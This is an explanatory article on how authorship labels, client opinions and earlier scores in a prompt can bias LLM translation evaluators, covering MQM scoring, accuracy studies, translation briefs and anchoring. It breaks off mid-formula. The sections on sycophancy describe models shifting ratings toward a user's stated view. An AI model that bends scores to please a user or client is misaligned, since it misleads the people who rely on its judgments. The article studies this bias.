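# How Authorship Labels, Client Opinions and Expected Ratings Can Bias Automated Translation Scoring

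## How language models score translations

Translation quality evaluation means judging how faithfully a translation conveys the meaning of its source and how well it reads in the target language. The result is usually a number that people use to make decisions. The European Parliament summarizes each evaluation in a report that multiplies minor errors by 50, major errors by 150 and critical errors by 1,500, and also weights errors by type. Developers of machine translation (MT), or translation by software, compare systems' average scores before deciding which one to release. In 2026 the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) added a task in which software must identify error-free segments, which WMT (2026) describes as text that people can publish "without further human intervention". A segment is the unit that an evaluator scores, usually a sentence or a short paragraph.

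Having professional linguists score translations is slow and expensive. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) recorded a median of 14 minutes per segment for their experts and estimated that one expert pass over 10,000 segments costs about $48,920. With one call per segment to a large language model (LLM), the same job costs between $20 and $385, depending on the model. This difference helps explain why LLMs have become a standard tool for the task. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts on instruction, and a translation evaluator is an LLM judge that scores translations.

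A language model that scores translations works from a prompt containing the source text and the translation. The prompt may also include the translator's name, a client's complaint or an earlier rating. If changing this extra information changes the score of the same translation, the score partly reflects something other than the translation.

### Three kinds of automatic evaluator

Early automatic metrics such as BLEU (2002) counted how many words and phrases a translation shared with a human reference translation. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that under these metrics a correct translation loses points for using different words.

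Trained metrics came next. Their developers fine-tune a multilingual neural network on translations that people have already rated, so that its output tracks the ratings. COMET and MetricX are the best-known families. Some versions still need a reference translation, while others do quality estimation (QE), which predicts a translation's quality from only the source and the translation. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) describes COMETKiwi and MetricX-25-QE as QE metrics that return a single number. A related metric, xCOMET, also marks error spans (stretches of text it classifies as wrong) and gives each a severity. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents two metrics built on Google's open model Gemma 3, MetricX-25, which predicts a score, and GemSpanEval, which marks errors.

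A general-purpose LLM can score translations without any training on ratings. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, gave GPT models a source sentence, its translation and the names of the two languages, and asked for a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"), a method they called GEMBA. Without a reference translation, GPT-4's average scores put 87.6% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human experts had, against 78.8% for COMETKiwi. The scores for individual segments were much less informative, since about 60% of them were exactly 95.

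*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), published later the same year by the same two researchers, asks the model for a list of errors instead of a number. The model sees three fixed worked examples before it lists the errors in a new translation. The method is named after Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which a human annotator marks each error and assigns it a type and a severity, and a formula then calculates the score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter scheme, annotators mark errors with a severity but no type, and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. WMT's organisers used GEMBA-ESA, the LLM version of ESA, to produce the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). Outside information can bias an MQM score only through the listed errors, whereas under ESA it can also influence the choice of final score directly.

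The design of the 2023 papers is still in use. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) kept most of the earlier instructions, moved to GPT-4.1-mini and added the full source document. Trained metrics are still used too. For its 2026 error-marking task, WMT (2026) planned to run xCOMET as a baseline alongside general models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

### From a list of errors to a number

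The arithmetic of MQM is short. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, sets out the version in use at WMT: a minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a translation so bad that it no longer counts as one ("non-translation") costs 25. A segment cannot fall below −25, which is also what five major errors cost. In symbols,

$$S = \max\bigl(-25,\; -(5M + m + 0.1p + 25n)\bigr)$$

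where $M$ is the number of major errors, $m$ the number of minor errors other than punctuation, $p$ the number of minor punctuation errors, and $n$ is 1 for a non-translation and 0 otherwise. A perfect segment scores 0.

Take the German sentence "Die Sitzung beginnt am Donnerstag um neun Uhr" and the translation "The meeting begin on Tuesday at nine o'clok".

| In the translation | Correct version | Type | Severity | Points |
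|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Thursday | accuracy, mistranslation | major | 5 |
| begin | begins | fluency, grammar | minor | 1 |
| o'clok | o'clock | fluency, spelling | minor | 1 |

The score is −(5 + 1 + 1) = −7. Other conventions give different scores for the same list of errors. For 2026, WMT converts error lists to a 100-point scale by subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, which gives this sentence a score of 85.

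GEMBA-MQM adds a third severity, critical, which deducts 25 points. The figure comes from the wider MQM scheme, for which the guide *Preliminary Stage* lists default multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25. In the GEMBA-MQM prompt, a critical error inhibits comprehension, while a major error disrupts the flow but leaves the message understandable. The wrong weekday fits neither description well, because the English is clear but sends people to the meeting on the wrong day. An evaluator that labels it critical gives a score of −27, or −25 after the floor, so a single severity label can outweigh everything else in the list. Junczys-Dowmunt's software applies no floor, and one of the segments in the paper scores −50 in one run and −55 in another. Anyone comparing two "MQM scores" therefore has to check which rules produced them.

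LLMs assign those labels unevenly. Kim tested GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o on Chinese–English segments, in a set with equal shares of major and minor errors. The model labelled 64% of the cases major and 19% minor. In a second set, where half of the translations were flawless, it recognised none of the flawless ones. That result probably understates the model's ability, because Kim's method puts tags around a stretch of text and has the model classify it, which may itself suggest an error. The tagging does not explain the model's preference for "major" over "minor" as easily.

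Researchers disagree about whether the surplus errors are real. Junczys-Dowmunt regards many as spurious. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found that GPT-4o listed 3.29 errors per Chinese–English segment where human annotators had listed 1.59. But in the samples they checked, most of the extra errors were real but subtle, such as "the battery is working" for a phrase that means the battery is in use. Kocmi and Federmann give a clear example of spurious errors from GPT-3.5 Turbo. An early version of their prompt included an error class for local conventions, and the model flagged "16.50 Euros" in a correct translation from Czech, apparently because Czechs do not pay in euros. That class accounted for 32% of all errors. When the researchers deleted it from the prompt, about half of those errors moved to other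 classes and the other half disappeared, although the translations were the same. The researchers changed the instructions, not what the model was told about the translator, but the result shows that an error list depends partly on the prompt.

### How accurate the evaluators are

Popov and colleagues at Yandex and HSE University published the most detailed recent measurement in October 2026. They took 300 English segments from the 2024 and 2025 WMT tests and paired each with two Russian translations. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in every translation. The researchers used two of the three annotations as the standard and scored the third linguist against each of them, just as they scored the machines.

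Their main measure is span F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low if either is low. Precision is the share of the evaluator's error spans that match one of the experts', and recall is the share of the experts' spans that the evaluator also found. Two spans match if they overlap by at least one character. The last column of the table instead shows how often the evaluator picked the better of two translations of the same source, according to the experts' MQM scores.

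| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | Span F1 | Better translation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| Ordinary WMT annotators | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 42.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 58.3% |
| GEMBA-ESA (GPT-5.4) | 24.9 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 57.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-5.4) | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 58.7% |
| New prompt, one model (GPT-5.4) | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0% |
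| New prompt, three models combined | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3% |

In the expert row, trained linguists with the same guidelines agreed on fewer than half of the errors. The translations were good (9.3 out of 10 on average), and the errors in good translations are mostly small and debatable. GEMBA-MQM had low recall here, missing about three quarters of the errors the experts marked. The same method looked too strict in Kim's test, and much of the difference is probably due to the human annotations it was compared against. Each of Popov and colleagues' experts marked more than five errors per segment, several times as many as the annotators in the data that Wang and colleagues used, though the segments in the two collections also differ.

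The best setup ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately, then had Claude merge the three reports. It scored 52.1, compared with 45.5 for the expert. The merged report overlapped more with two experts' marks than a third expert's did, under a rule that accepts one shared character, so the higher score doesn't show that the setup has more linguistic skill than the expert. Popov and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which gives credit in proportion to the overlap. Precision then fell by 5.7 points for the expert and by 14 to 20 points for the single-model evaluators, because the models mark longer stretches of text. From their figures, the expert's F1 is about 40 under that rule, ahead of the Claude version at 36.8 and the Gemini version at 39.6. The expert was better than every machine in the table at picking the better translation under either rule.

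Results on other languages and data sets are less encouraging. With the settings they had developed for Russian, Popov and colleagues' three-model setup scored 49.9 on Chinese–English, where a second human annotator scored 42.9, but only 18.2 on English–Italian, where the human scored 22.6. In the same month, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared four LLMs with human annotators on WMT data from 2023. Humans agreed with one another at a span F1 of 0.51, and the best model agreed with them at 0.44. Three of the four models nearly matched human agreement on major errors, but on minor errors the models reached only 0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33 between humans. These models were older or smaller than those in *Beyond Prompts* and were given no examples, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. But good translations differ from one another in their minor errors, and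 an evaluator that is unsure about those is most easily swayed.

Evaluators do better at ranking whole systems than at grading single segments. In Guttmann and colleagues' comparison on three language pairs from 2025, GEMBA-MQM V2 scored 0.84 for how well it ordered translation systems, compared with 0.71 for a second human annotator. On single segments, its accuracy was 0.63 and the human's was 0.56. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large LLMs were strong at the system level, while older metrics with access to a reference beat them on segments. Averaging over hundreds of segments cancels random mistakes, but it would not cancel the influence of a label that accompanies every segment from one system, because the label shifts the scores in the same direction each time.

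### What goes into an evaluation prompt

Guttmann and colleagues published their complete prompt, which makes it a convenient example. It gives the instructions in a long system message and the translation to be scored in a short user message.

| Part of the prompt | What Guttmann and colleagues put there | Where outside information could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Role | a quality-assurance assistant for a named language pair | a remark on who or what produced the translation |
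| Scoring rules | a scale up to 100, three severities, a list of error types | a client's opinion, or the rating that someone expects |
| Worked examples | three short translations, with scores of 82, 45 and 100 | author names or verdicts attached to the examples |
| Input record | source language, source text, translation language, translation | system name, file name, job metadata, an earlier score |
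| Output format | a list of permitted fields | a score field that already contains last month's result |

In the published version, the right-hand column is empty. The user message has four fields, and none of them concerns the translator or the client. Junczys-Dowmunt's prompt also includes the whole source document, so such information could enter through the headers, comments and job notes that real documents contain.

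Information that could bias a score can leak into the prompt by accident. The official WMT test file for 2026 stores each translation under the name of the system that produced it. Each record also has an identifier made up of the test set, languages, domain, document and segment, and some records include the file names of screenshots or videos. Another field shows whether the reference translation came from a human translator, a human who corrected machine output, or a machine. Developers can keep all of this out by copying only the source and the translation into the prompt, but pasting in the whole record is less work and reveals which company's system the model is grading. Translation agencies' own files probably contain similar information, such as a freelancer's name in a file name, a project manager's note or a reviewer's earlier mark.

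A framing cue is information in the prompt that changes neither the text nor the requirements it must meet, such as "This translation is by GPT-4.1" or "The client was unhappy with the last delivery." "Address the reader formally" is not a framing cue, because it makes using the informal pronoun an error.

The cue effect is the score given with a framing cue minus the score given to the same translation without it:

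$$\text{cue effect} = S(\text{source, translation, cue}) - S(\text{source, translation})$$

Suppose the sentence about the meeting scores −7 on its own. With a note that a senior translator wrote it, the model lists the same three errors but rates the wrong weekday as a minor error. The score rises to −3, so the cue effect is +4. A positive value means the cue raised the score.

In a blind evaluation, the evaluator has no information about who produced the text or what others thought of it. GEMBA-MQM, the best-known prompt in the field, is not quite blind, because it opens by describing the model as an annotator of *machine* translation. Its second version keeps the phrase. The WMT data on which Kocmi and Federmann tested the method also included human translations, so the model graded human work under a machine label. Because every text had the same label, the label alone could not favour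 one system. The published accuracy figures cannot show whether it makes the model stricter overall or hides a difference that would otherwise appear.

A cue effect also has to exceed the random variation between runs. Junczys-Dowmunt had GPT-4.1-mini score one German translation of a newspaper headline ten times with an identical prompt. Five runs gave −6, three gave −11, and the other two gave −50 and −55. Someone who scored that headline once with an author's name and once without could have measured a difference of 49 points in either direction even if the name had no effect. Junczys-Dowmunt discards outliers and takes an average that favours the mildest scores, which gives −8.5 for this headline. Applied to cue effects, the same idea means scoring a translation repeatedly with and without the cue.

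Trained metrics are a useful comparison because they have no separate input for notes. COMETKiwi takes only a source text and a translation, so its cue effect is zero as long as those two texts are unchanged. If someone pasted a translator's name or a client's opinion into the source text, the metric would score the translation as if it should have included that note. Trained metrics help most when the translations differ. If an LLM gives a batch labelled "human" higher scores than a batch labelled "machine", the human batch may simply be better. A trained metric's scores for the two batches give an estimate of that quality gap that the labels cannot have influenced.

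The estimate is rough, given how low xCOMET is in the table above. The missing fields are also a drawback. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* notes that a multilingual QE metric can give high scores to fluent output in the wrong language, whereas the GEMBA-ESA prompt names the target language. A trained metric is also shielded from framing cues only during scoring, because the ratings it was trained on may have come from an LLM. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate more than 30,000 segments and trained COMET models on the result, which performed about as well as models trained on human annotations. If the prompts used to create such training data contained framing cues, those cues could influence every score the metric later produces, and comparing its scores with and without a cue would not reveal this.

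## What the client requires and what the client thinks

A client's email can contain an instruction, a description of the readers, a complaint about the last delivery and a reminder that the contract is up for renewal. Pasting the whole email into an evaluation prompt gives the model all four, but only the instruction and the description of the readers should affect the score.

The English sentence "You can cancel your contract at any time" can be translated into German as "Du kannst deinen Vertrag jederzeit kündigen." This translation is complete and grammatical, but it uses the informal word for "you", *du*, rather than the formal *Sie*. The formal version is "Sie können Ihren Vertrag jederzeit kündigen." The table gives the score the informal version should get under WMT's MQM rules with each note in the prompt, assuming the wrong form of address counts as one major error.

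| Note in the prompt | Kind of note | Correct score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | nothing rules out *du* |
| "Use formal address." | requirement | −5 | *du* breaks an instruction |
| "The readers are customers of a private bank, mostly over 60." | fact about the audience | −5 | these readers expect *Sie* |
| "The client was delighted with this translation." | verdict | 0 | same text, same requirements |
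| "The agency's contract depends on this score." | incentive | 0 | same text, same requirements |

The instruction changes the score because it turns *du* into an error. The note about the bank's customers has the same effect, but only if the evaluator knows how German banks write to older people. If the note were instead "The readers are members of a youth football club", the same reasoning would leave the score at 0.

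The client's delight should not affect the score. If the client had asked for formal address and then loved the informal version, the score would still be −5. The note about the contract is a good reason to check the sentence twice, but it doesn't change whether *du* is correct.

When a note is hard to classify, it helps to ask whether the translator could have followed it while translating. A translator can follow instructions to use formal address or write for bank customers over 60, but not a note like "The client was delighted", because the client reacts only after the translation exists.

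Requirements and facts about the audience belong in the translation brief, the client's statement of what the translation is for and what it must comply with. In *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (He, 2024), a brief covers the text's function, its readers, the time and place of reading, the medium and the reason for the translation. The brief He wrote for ChatGPT also calls the source text's author "a well-known science writer". A translator might take that as a hint about style, but it would be strange in an evaluation prompt because it praises the author without setting any requirement.

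### How the standards define quality

In *Defining Translation Quality*, Koby, Fields and colleagues (2014) offer two definitions because the five authors could not agree on one. Under the broad definition, which MQM uses, a good translation is as accurate and fluent as its audience and purpose require, meets all other specifications that client and provider have negotiated, and takes the end users' needs into account. Under the narrow definition, a good translation completely transfers the source's message, including nuance and style, into correct and culturally appropriate language. Supporters of the narrow definition think many requirements apply to every translation, so nobody has to write them down.

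The two camps would disagree about using *du* with the bank's customers. On the narrow view, it is wrong in a letter from a private bank even if the brief never mentions forms of address, while on the broad view the brief should have mentioned them. QTLaunchPad's *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013), an early MQM document from the EU-funded project that developed the scheme, combines elements of both positions. It gives *du* in a German legal notice as an example of an error, without mentioning any instruction from the client, but it also tells reviewers to count errors only with respect to the specifications. To illustrate this, it says a translator working into Hungarian can leave out an explanation that Hungarians put the family name first, because every reader already knows.

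The formal standards tie evaluation to specifications more strictly. ISO's *Translation services* (ISO 5060, 2024) defines evaluation as comparing a translation with its source and classifying errors "with respect to translation evaluation specifications" to reach a quality rating. Under ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), the current edition of F2575, the parties agree on written specifications before production starts and evaluate the finished project against them. The ASTM standard mentions the client's expectations only as something the specifications should capture in advance. It also accepts that a text can have many correct translations, depending on those specifications.

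W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary for the scheme, is the most explicit about what an evaluator may look at. It describes quality evaluation as finding out whether a product meets its requirements "through inspection and measurement of product properties". Formal address is a property of the German sentence, unlike the client's delight. The glossary defines a requirement more loosely, including needs and expectations that are only "generally implied". That wording covers the bank customers' expectation of *Sie*, but it causes trouble later, when a client complains about something nobody had specified.

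Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, turn these definitions into a procedure. The evaluators first get the specifications, then choose error categories that fit them, and then weight and count the errors. In an optional fourth step, experts or users comment on whether the translation is persuasive or clear, but their comments are kept separate from the error score. A client's opinion therefore has a place in the procedure but isn't used to count the errors.

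Kayano and Sugawara's own test shows why evaluators need the brief. They took investor texts from 33 listed Japanese companies and compared five English versions of each. Experts and users both gave the highest ratings to the versions by an LLM that had the brief in its prompt. The companies' official translations scored lower, mainly because of their style. An automatic metric gave higher scores to ordinary machine translation, probably because such metrics don't take a brief as input and so can't measure how well a text follows it.

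### An LLM judge with the brief in its prompt

The largest test of an LLM judge that receives the client's instructions is in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, June 2026). Several models translated English sentences with and without an instruction such as "Translate as a casual, sarcastic message between female friends in a messenger chat." One model translated "I am glad that you agree" into French with the formal *vous* when it had no instruction, but used the informal *tu* and a lighter tone when it had this one.

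The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Its prompt contained the source sentence, the instruction and the translation, but did not indicate whether the translating model had received the instruction. The judge marked error spans and gave two scores from 0 to 100. The translation rating, which follows the ESA scheme, measured how well the meaning survived. The other score, which Merx and colleagues call adaptedness, measured how well the translation fitted the instruction. The prompt therefore gave the judge the requirement without anyone's opinion of the result.

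One native speaker of each of five languages scored 160 translations in the same way. For the translation rating, the correlation between judge and human was 0.87 in French and Indonesian, 0.80 in Ukrainian, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in Khmer. For fit to the instruction, it was lower and varied more, from 0.82 in French to 0.57 in Ukrainian and 0.54 in Khmer. These figures are high for translation scoring, where Merx and colleagues cite 0.48 as a typical correlation between two human annotators using ESA. But the 0.48 comes from other texts. And because each language had only one annotator, the study can't show whether the judge scores well or its scores just happen to match that person's taste.

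Separate scores for meaning and fit turned out to be useful because they sometimes differ. In the human annotations, the gap was more than 20 points for 12% of the translations overall and 21% of the conversational texts. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

Merx and colleagues then removed the instruction from the judge's prompt and asked only for the translation rating, on 504 sentences each for French and Khmer. With the instruction in the prompt, the judge had rated translations made to follow it 2.4 points higher in French and 1.2 points higher in Khmer than those made without it. When the instruction was removed, the same translations scored 2.3 points lower than the others in French and 3.4 points lower in Khmer. The judge apparently treated deliberate adaptations as departures from the source.

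The same figures also show what an instruction does to the score of an unchanged translation. (The first Khmer figure in the middle column follows from the reported difference of 3.4 points.)

| Translations | Judge without the instruction | Judge with the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, made without the instruction | 98.7 | 95.0 | −3.7 |
| French, made to the instruction | 96.3 | 97.4 | +1.1 |
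| Khmer, made without the instruction | 84.8 | 76.8 | −8.0 |
| Khmer, made to the instruction | 81.4 | 78.0 | −3.4 |

In both languages, the instruction shifted the difference between the two groups' scores by almost the same amount, about 4.7 points, in favour of the translations written to follow it. A requirement should have this effect, because a translation that ignores it should lose points. In Khmer, both groups scored lower, perhaps because even the adapted translations only partly met the instruction. A note such as "The client was delighted" gives translators nothing to follow, so any effect it has will most likely move both groups' scores in the same direction.

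The comparison is imperfect because the judge without the instruction gave one score and the other gave two, so they differed in task as well as information. Merx and colleagues add that the judge without the instruction worked from a single sentence with no context, and that they have no human ratings made under the same conditions. That judge may simply have been worse. Their finding about fit to the instruction is better supported, because it held when they hid the source sentence from the judge.

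Another of their experiments shows why describing the audience is riskier than stating a requirement directly. They asked Gemma 3 to translate a post from "a public discussion forum between two people who have just met" and expected formal language. Only 7.4% of the scorable German translations used it, compared with 89.8% in Hindi. The model was probably right, since German speakers tend to use *du* with strangers online. An evaluator has to make the same inference as the translator, so a client who wants *Sie* on a German forum should ask for it explicitly.

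### When the user's opinion moves the score

If a client's verdict on a translation changes its score, the obvious suspicion is sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a position paper by Li, Barry and colleagues (May 2026), defines sycophancy by three conditions that must all hold: the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the model's answer shifts towards it; and the shift reduces accuracy or independent reasoning, or withholds a correction that the user needed. To test the third condition, the paper suggests asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different.

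Suppose the brief requires formal address, and the evaluator lists *du* as a major error, giving a score of −5. A project manager then says she loves the translation, and the evaluator changes the error to minor, raising the score to −1. She has expressed a preference, the score has moved towards it, and no honest adviser would think *du* less serious because she likes the sentence, so all three conditions hold. If she had instead said that the client had changed the brief to informal address, the score should have risen to 0, and Li and colleagues would call that appropriate updating.

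A cue effect meets only the first two conditions. Whether the shift also reduces accuracy depends on what the evaluator was supposed to measure. The framework concerns the user's opinions, while a translation prompt often reports the opinion of a client who isn't part of the conversation. An evaluator might weigh the two differently, so results from a test with "I love this translation" may not apply to "The client loved this translation."

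In the best-known early experiment on this kind of shift, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Comments on the same text were more favourable when the user had claimed to really like it and less favourable when the user had claimed to dislike it. The models are now several generations old, and they gave free-form feedback, which leaves room for politeness that a numerical score does not.

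Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, measured how a user's stated view shifts the ratings given by three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models rated morally ambiguous situations from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). In one situation, a financial analyst uses unapproved software for a budget report because he believes it reduces errors. Each prompt contained either the situation alone or the situation and the user's view, for example "I think this is not ok" with a rating of −2. Stronger statements of the user's view gave a rating of −5 or +5 and claimed that there was a clear consensus. The study covered 25 situations in five moral domains and ran every prompt 33 times, for a total of 12,375 ratings.

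They calculate how far the model moved towards the user as

$$\psi = |B - T| - |I - T|$$

where $B$ is the average rating without the user's view, $I$ the average rating with it, and $T$ the rating that the user stated. A positive value means that the model ended up closer to the user. The table gives the average ratings for GPT-5.4 Mini, the version that followed users most broadly.

| Domain | No opinion | User says −5 | User says −2 | User says +2 | User says +5 |
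|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and harm | −1.72 | −4.09 | −2.06 | 0.52 | −1.25 |
| Fairness and cheating | −2.06 | −4.61 | −2.21 | −0.99 | −2.90 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −1.33 | −4.24 | −2.00 | 1.59 | −1.21 |
| Authority and subversion | 0.32 | −3.45 | −2.00 | 1.66 | 0.39 |
| Liberty and oppression | −1.85 | −4.13 | −1.88 | −0.22 | −1.58 |

In the authority domain, users who said −5 lowered the average from 0.32 to −3.45, so $\psi$ is 5.32 − 1.55 = 3.77, more than a third of the scale. Users who said +5 had hardly any effect, although there was more room to move in their direction. (The −2.90 in the fairness row is probably a misprint, because the paper's own $\psi$ for that cell is almost zero.) Mild approval did influence Mini, so the model did not ignore all praise. A rating of +5 for something dubious may have been too implausible to follow.

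The flagship model's scores moved less. When the user said −5, its average fell from −2.35 to −3.79 on care and harm, and from −3.43 to −4.65 on fairness. Its other results are harder to use. The figures for loyalty contradict one another, and for users who said +5, the reported values of $\psi$ have the opposite sign from the averages beside them. This sign error matters little overall, because those averages moved by at most about a third of a point in the remaining domains.

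Every opinion came with a number, so these results don't measure how much a user's dislike lowers a score. Two of Mini's averages were exactly the user's −2, which looks more like copying the number than agreeing with the person. When the user disapproved of cheating with a rating of −2, the flagship's rating became milder, moving from −3.43 to −2.46. Each domain also had only five situations, and since they were ambiguous by design, nobody can say which rating was accurate. Zhou and colleagues call their statistical results exploratory, and they tested only three versions of one model. The ratings met the second of Li and colleagues' conditions, a shift towards the user, mainly when the user disapproved. When users said +5, there was no statistically reliable shift towards them. It is still unknown whether any of the shifts made the ratings less accurate, which is the third condition.

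Other work tests for this bias without needing a known right answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Cheng and colleagues presented the same moral conflict from either side, and models sometimes endorsed whichever side the user took. Both endorsements can't be sound. The same method would work on translations. An experimenter could tell the evaluator in one run that the client was delighted and in another that the client was unhappy. If the score changes to match what the evaluator was told, the client's opinion has influenced it, whatever the translation's quality. However, none of the experiments described here used translations, and an evaluator that must list errors may behave differently from one that returns a single number.

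### Whether an evaluator should use the client's satisfaction

There is a serious argument that the client's opinion should affect the score. Good translations please clients more often than bad ones do, so a client's satisfaction is evidence of quality, and a rational judge uses all the evidence. The client may also know things that the evaluator doesn't, such as how the company's customers talk. LLM evaluators are quite unreliable on single segments, which makes extra evidence more valuable. There is also support for this argument in the literature on quality. Koby and colleagues describe quality management as a discipline in which quality is what the customer perceives relative to expectations, though they disagree sharply among themselves over whether the translation industry should adopt it.

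A little statistics makes the argument precise. Suppose the evaluator's own reading of a translation is $x$ and the client's opinion, on the same scale, is $y$. Both equal the true quality plus a random error, and the two errors are independent, with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$. The most accurate weighted average is then

$$\hat q = w\,x + (1-w)\,y, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

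If the evaluator's own estimate and the client's opinion are equally reliable, each gets half the weight, and the variance of the error is half of what either has alone. An evaluator that ignores the client loses this improvement. One that uses the client's opinion would show a positive cue effect when the client is satisfied, and the shift would make its scores more accurate on average.

This is right if the score is meant to be the best single guess, but it causes problems if someone uses the score as an independent measurement. Say the evaluator's own reading is 60 and the client's opinion is 90. An agency that averages the two gets 75. But if the evaluator has already taken the client's opinion into account and reports 75, the agency will average that with the client's 90 and get 82.5. Counting the client's opinion twice gives it three quarters of the weight and makes the variance of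 the error 25% higher than with the simple average.

Letting the client's opinion influence the score also ruins the score as a check on the client. Suppose clients like or dislike a set of equally good translations for reasons of their own. An evaluator working from the text alone would give scores unrelated to the clients' opinions, but if it gave those opinions half the weight, its scores would correlate with them at about 0.71. The agency would see this agreement and conclude that the complaints were justified, when the evaluator was largely repeating them.

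An agency that keeps the client's opinion separate from the translation score can combine the two later with whatever weights it likes. If it uses a blended score, it could avoid counting the client's opinion twice by leaving out its own client ratings or correcting for the overlap. But it can't correct for the overlap or recover the two separate numbers unless it knows how much weight the model gave to the client's opinion. Mini's ratings suggest that this weight is hard to predict, since a mild positive opinion moved the average by one to three points and an enthusiastic one moved it by almost nothing.

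Satisfaction is also weaker evidence than the formula assumes, because clients' errors aren't random. Koby and colleagues note that clients who read only one of the two languages often misjudge how rough a cheap translation will be, and complain even when it meets the specifications. These clients also can't notice a wrong date in a fluent sentence. In Kayano and Sugawara's study, companies had chosen to publish the official translations, so presumably somebody there was content with them, but the experts still rated them below the LLM's. A note that the client was happy may reflect a low price or fast delivery as much as the quality of the text.

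The objection still holds for some uses. A manager deciding which of last month's 200 deliveries to reread first needs the best available guess, so the data used to sort them should certainly include which clients were angry. But anyone who receives an MQM score expects to be able to trace it to a list of errors in the text, and those errors remain even if the client was delighted.

### A complaint about one word

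Specific complaints are harder, because they contain an opinion and possibly a requirement. Suppose the client receives the formal version of the sentence about the contract, "Sie können Ihren Vertrag jederzeit kündigen", and replies, "We are very disappointed. You used *Vertrag*. We always use *Auftrag*." *Vertrag* is the usual German word for a contract, but QTLaunchPad gives a nearly identical example of an error, in which the translator used *Vertrag* although a database of legal terms prescribes *Auftrag*.

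If the brief included such a database, *Vertrag* was an error before anyone complained, and the evaluator should mark it because of the database. The complaint adds only that someone overlooked an entry. The evaluator needs to see that entry but doesn't need to know that the client was disappointed.

Without a database, the client is stating the rule for the first time. An evaluator following ASTM's practice would not penalize this delivery for breaking it, since the parties never agreed on it. *Assessing Translation Quality with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (2015), a handout on the scheme, describes specifications as a possible basis for contractual obligations, so money may depend on whether the translator broke a rule or was never given one. The rule belongs in the brief for the next delivery. An agency may well want to score this delivery twice, under the original brief to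 judge the translator and under the new rule to find out how much needs changing.

A client's complaint can also reveal a requirement that was there all along. If a hospital objects to a layman's word in a text for surgeons, the requirement it has in mind would be "generally implied" under W3C's glossary, and the evaluator should have known it from the description of the readers. But Koby and colleagues note that clients frequently change their minds about style when they see the finished translation, and from the outside this looks much like an implied requirement. A model that has only the client's complaint to go on shouldn't be left to decide which it is.

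In a set of slides on quality, Melby, one of the five authors who could not agree on a definition, includes end users' satisfaction as one aspect of quality, with "dissatisfaction expressed in terms of specifications". Applying this to the email means rewriting it as a rule that an evaluator could check without knowing that anybody had complained, such as "Translate *contract* as *Auftrag*." The rule goes into the prompt if the agency accepts it. "We are very disappointed" is left out because it can't be rewritten as a rule.

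The neutral rule also makes it possible to measure how the client's disappointment affects the scores. The evaluator scores the same translation twice, once with the neutral rule in the prompt and once with the original complaint. Both prompts penalise *Vertrag*, so any difference in the scores comes from the client's wording. Sentences that don't mention a contract are especially informative, because a complaint about *Vertrag* gives no reason to lower their scores.

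Even then, a lower score isn't proof of bias. A complaint about terminology may make the evaluator search more thoroughly for wrong terms, and since evaluators normally miss many errors, some of the extra errors it reports could be real. A linguist who hasn't seen the complaint has to check them one by one to find out.

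## A previous or expected score in the prompt

The opinion in a prompt may also be a number. A quality form can still contain last month's score, a reviewer may see a colleague's mark, and a project manager may mention that a vendor usually gets 95. GPT-5.4 Mini's ratings in Zhou and colleagues' experiment already suggested that a number can have an effect of its own.

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a number or verdict seen beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

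Researchers often express the strength of the pull as an anchoring index:

$$A = \frac{\text{estimate after the high number} - \text{estimate after the low number}}{\text{high number} - \text{low number}}$$

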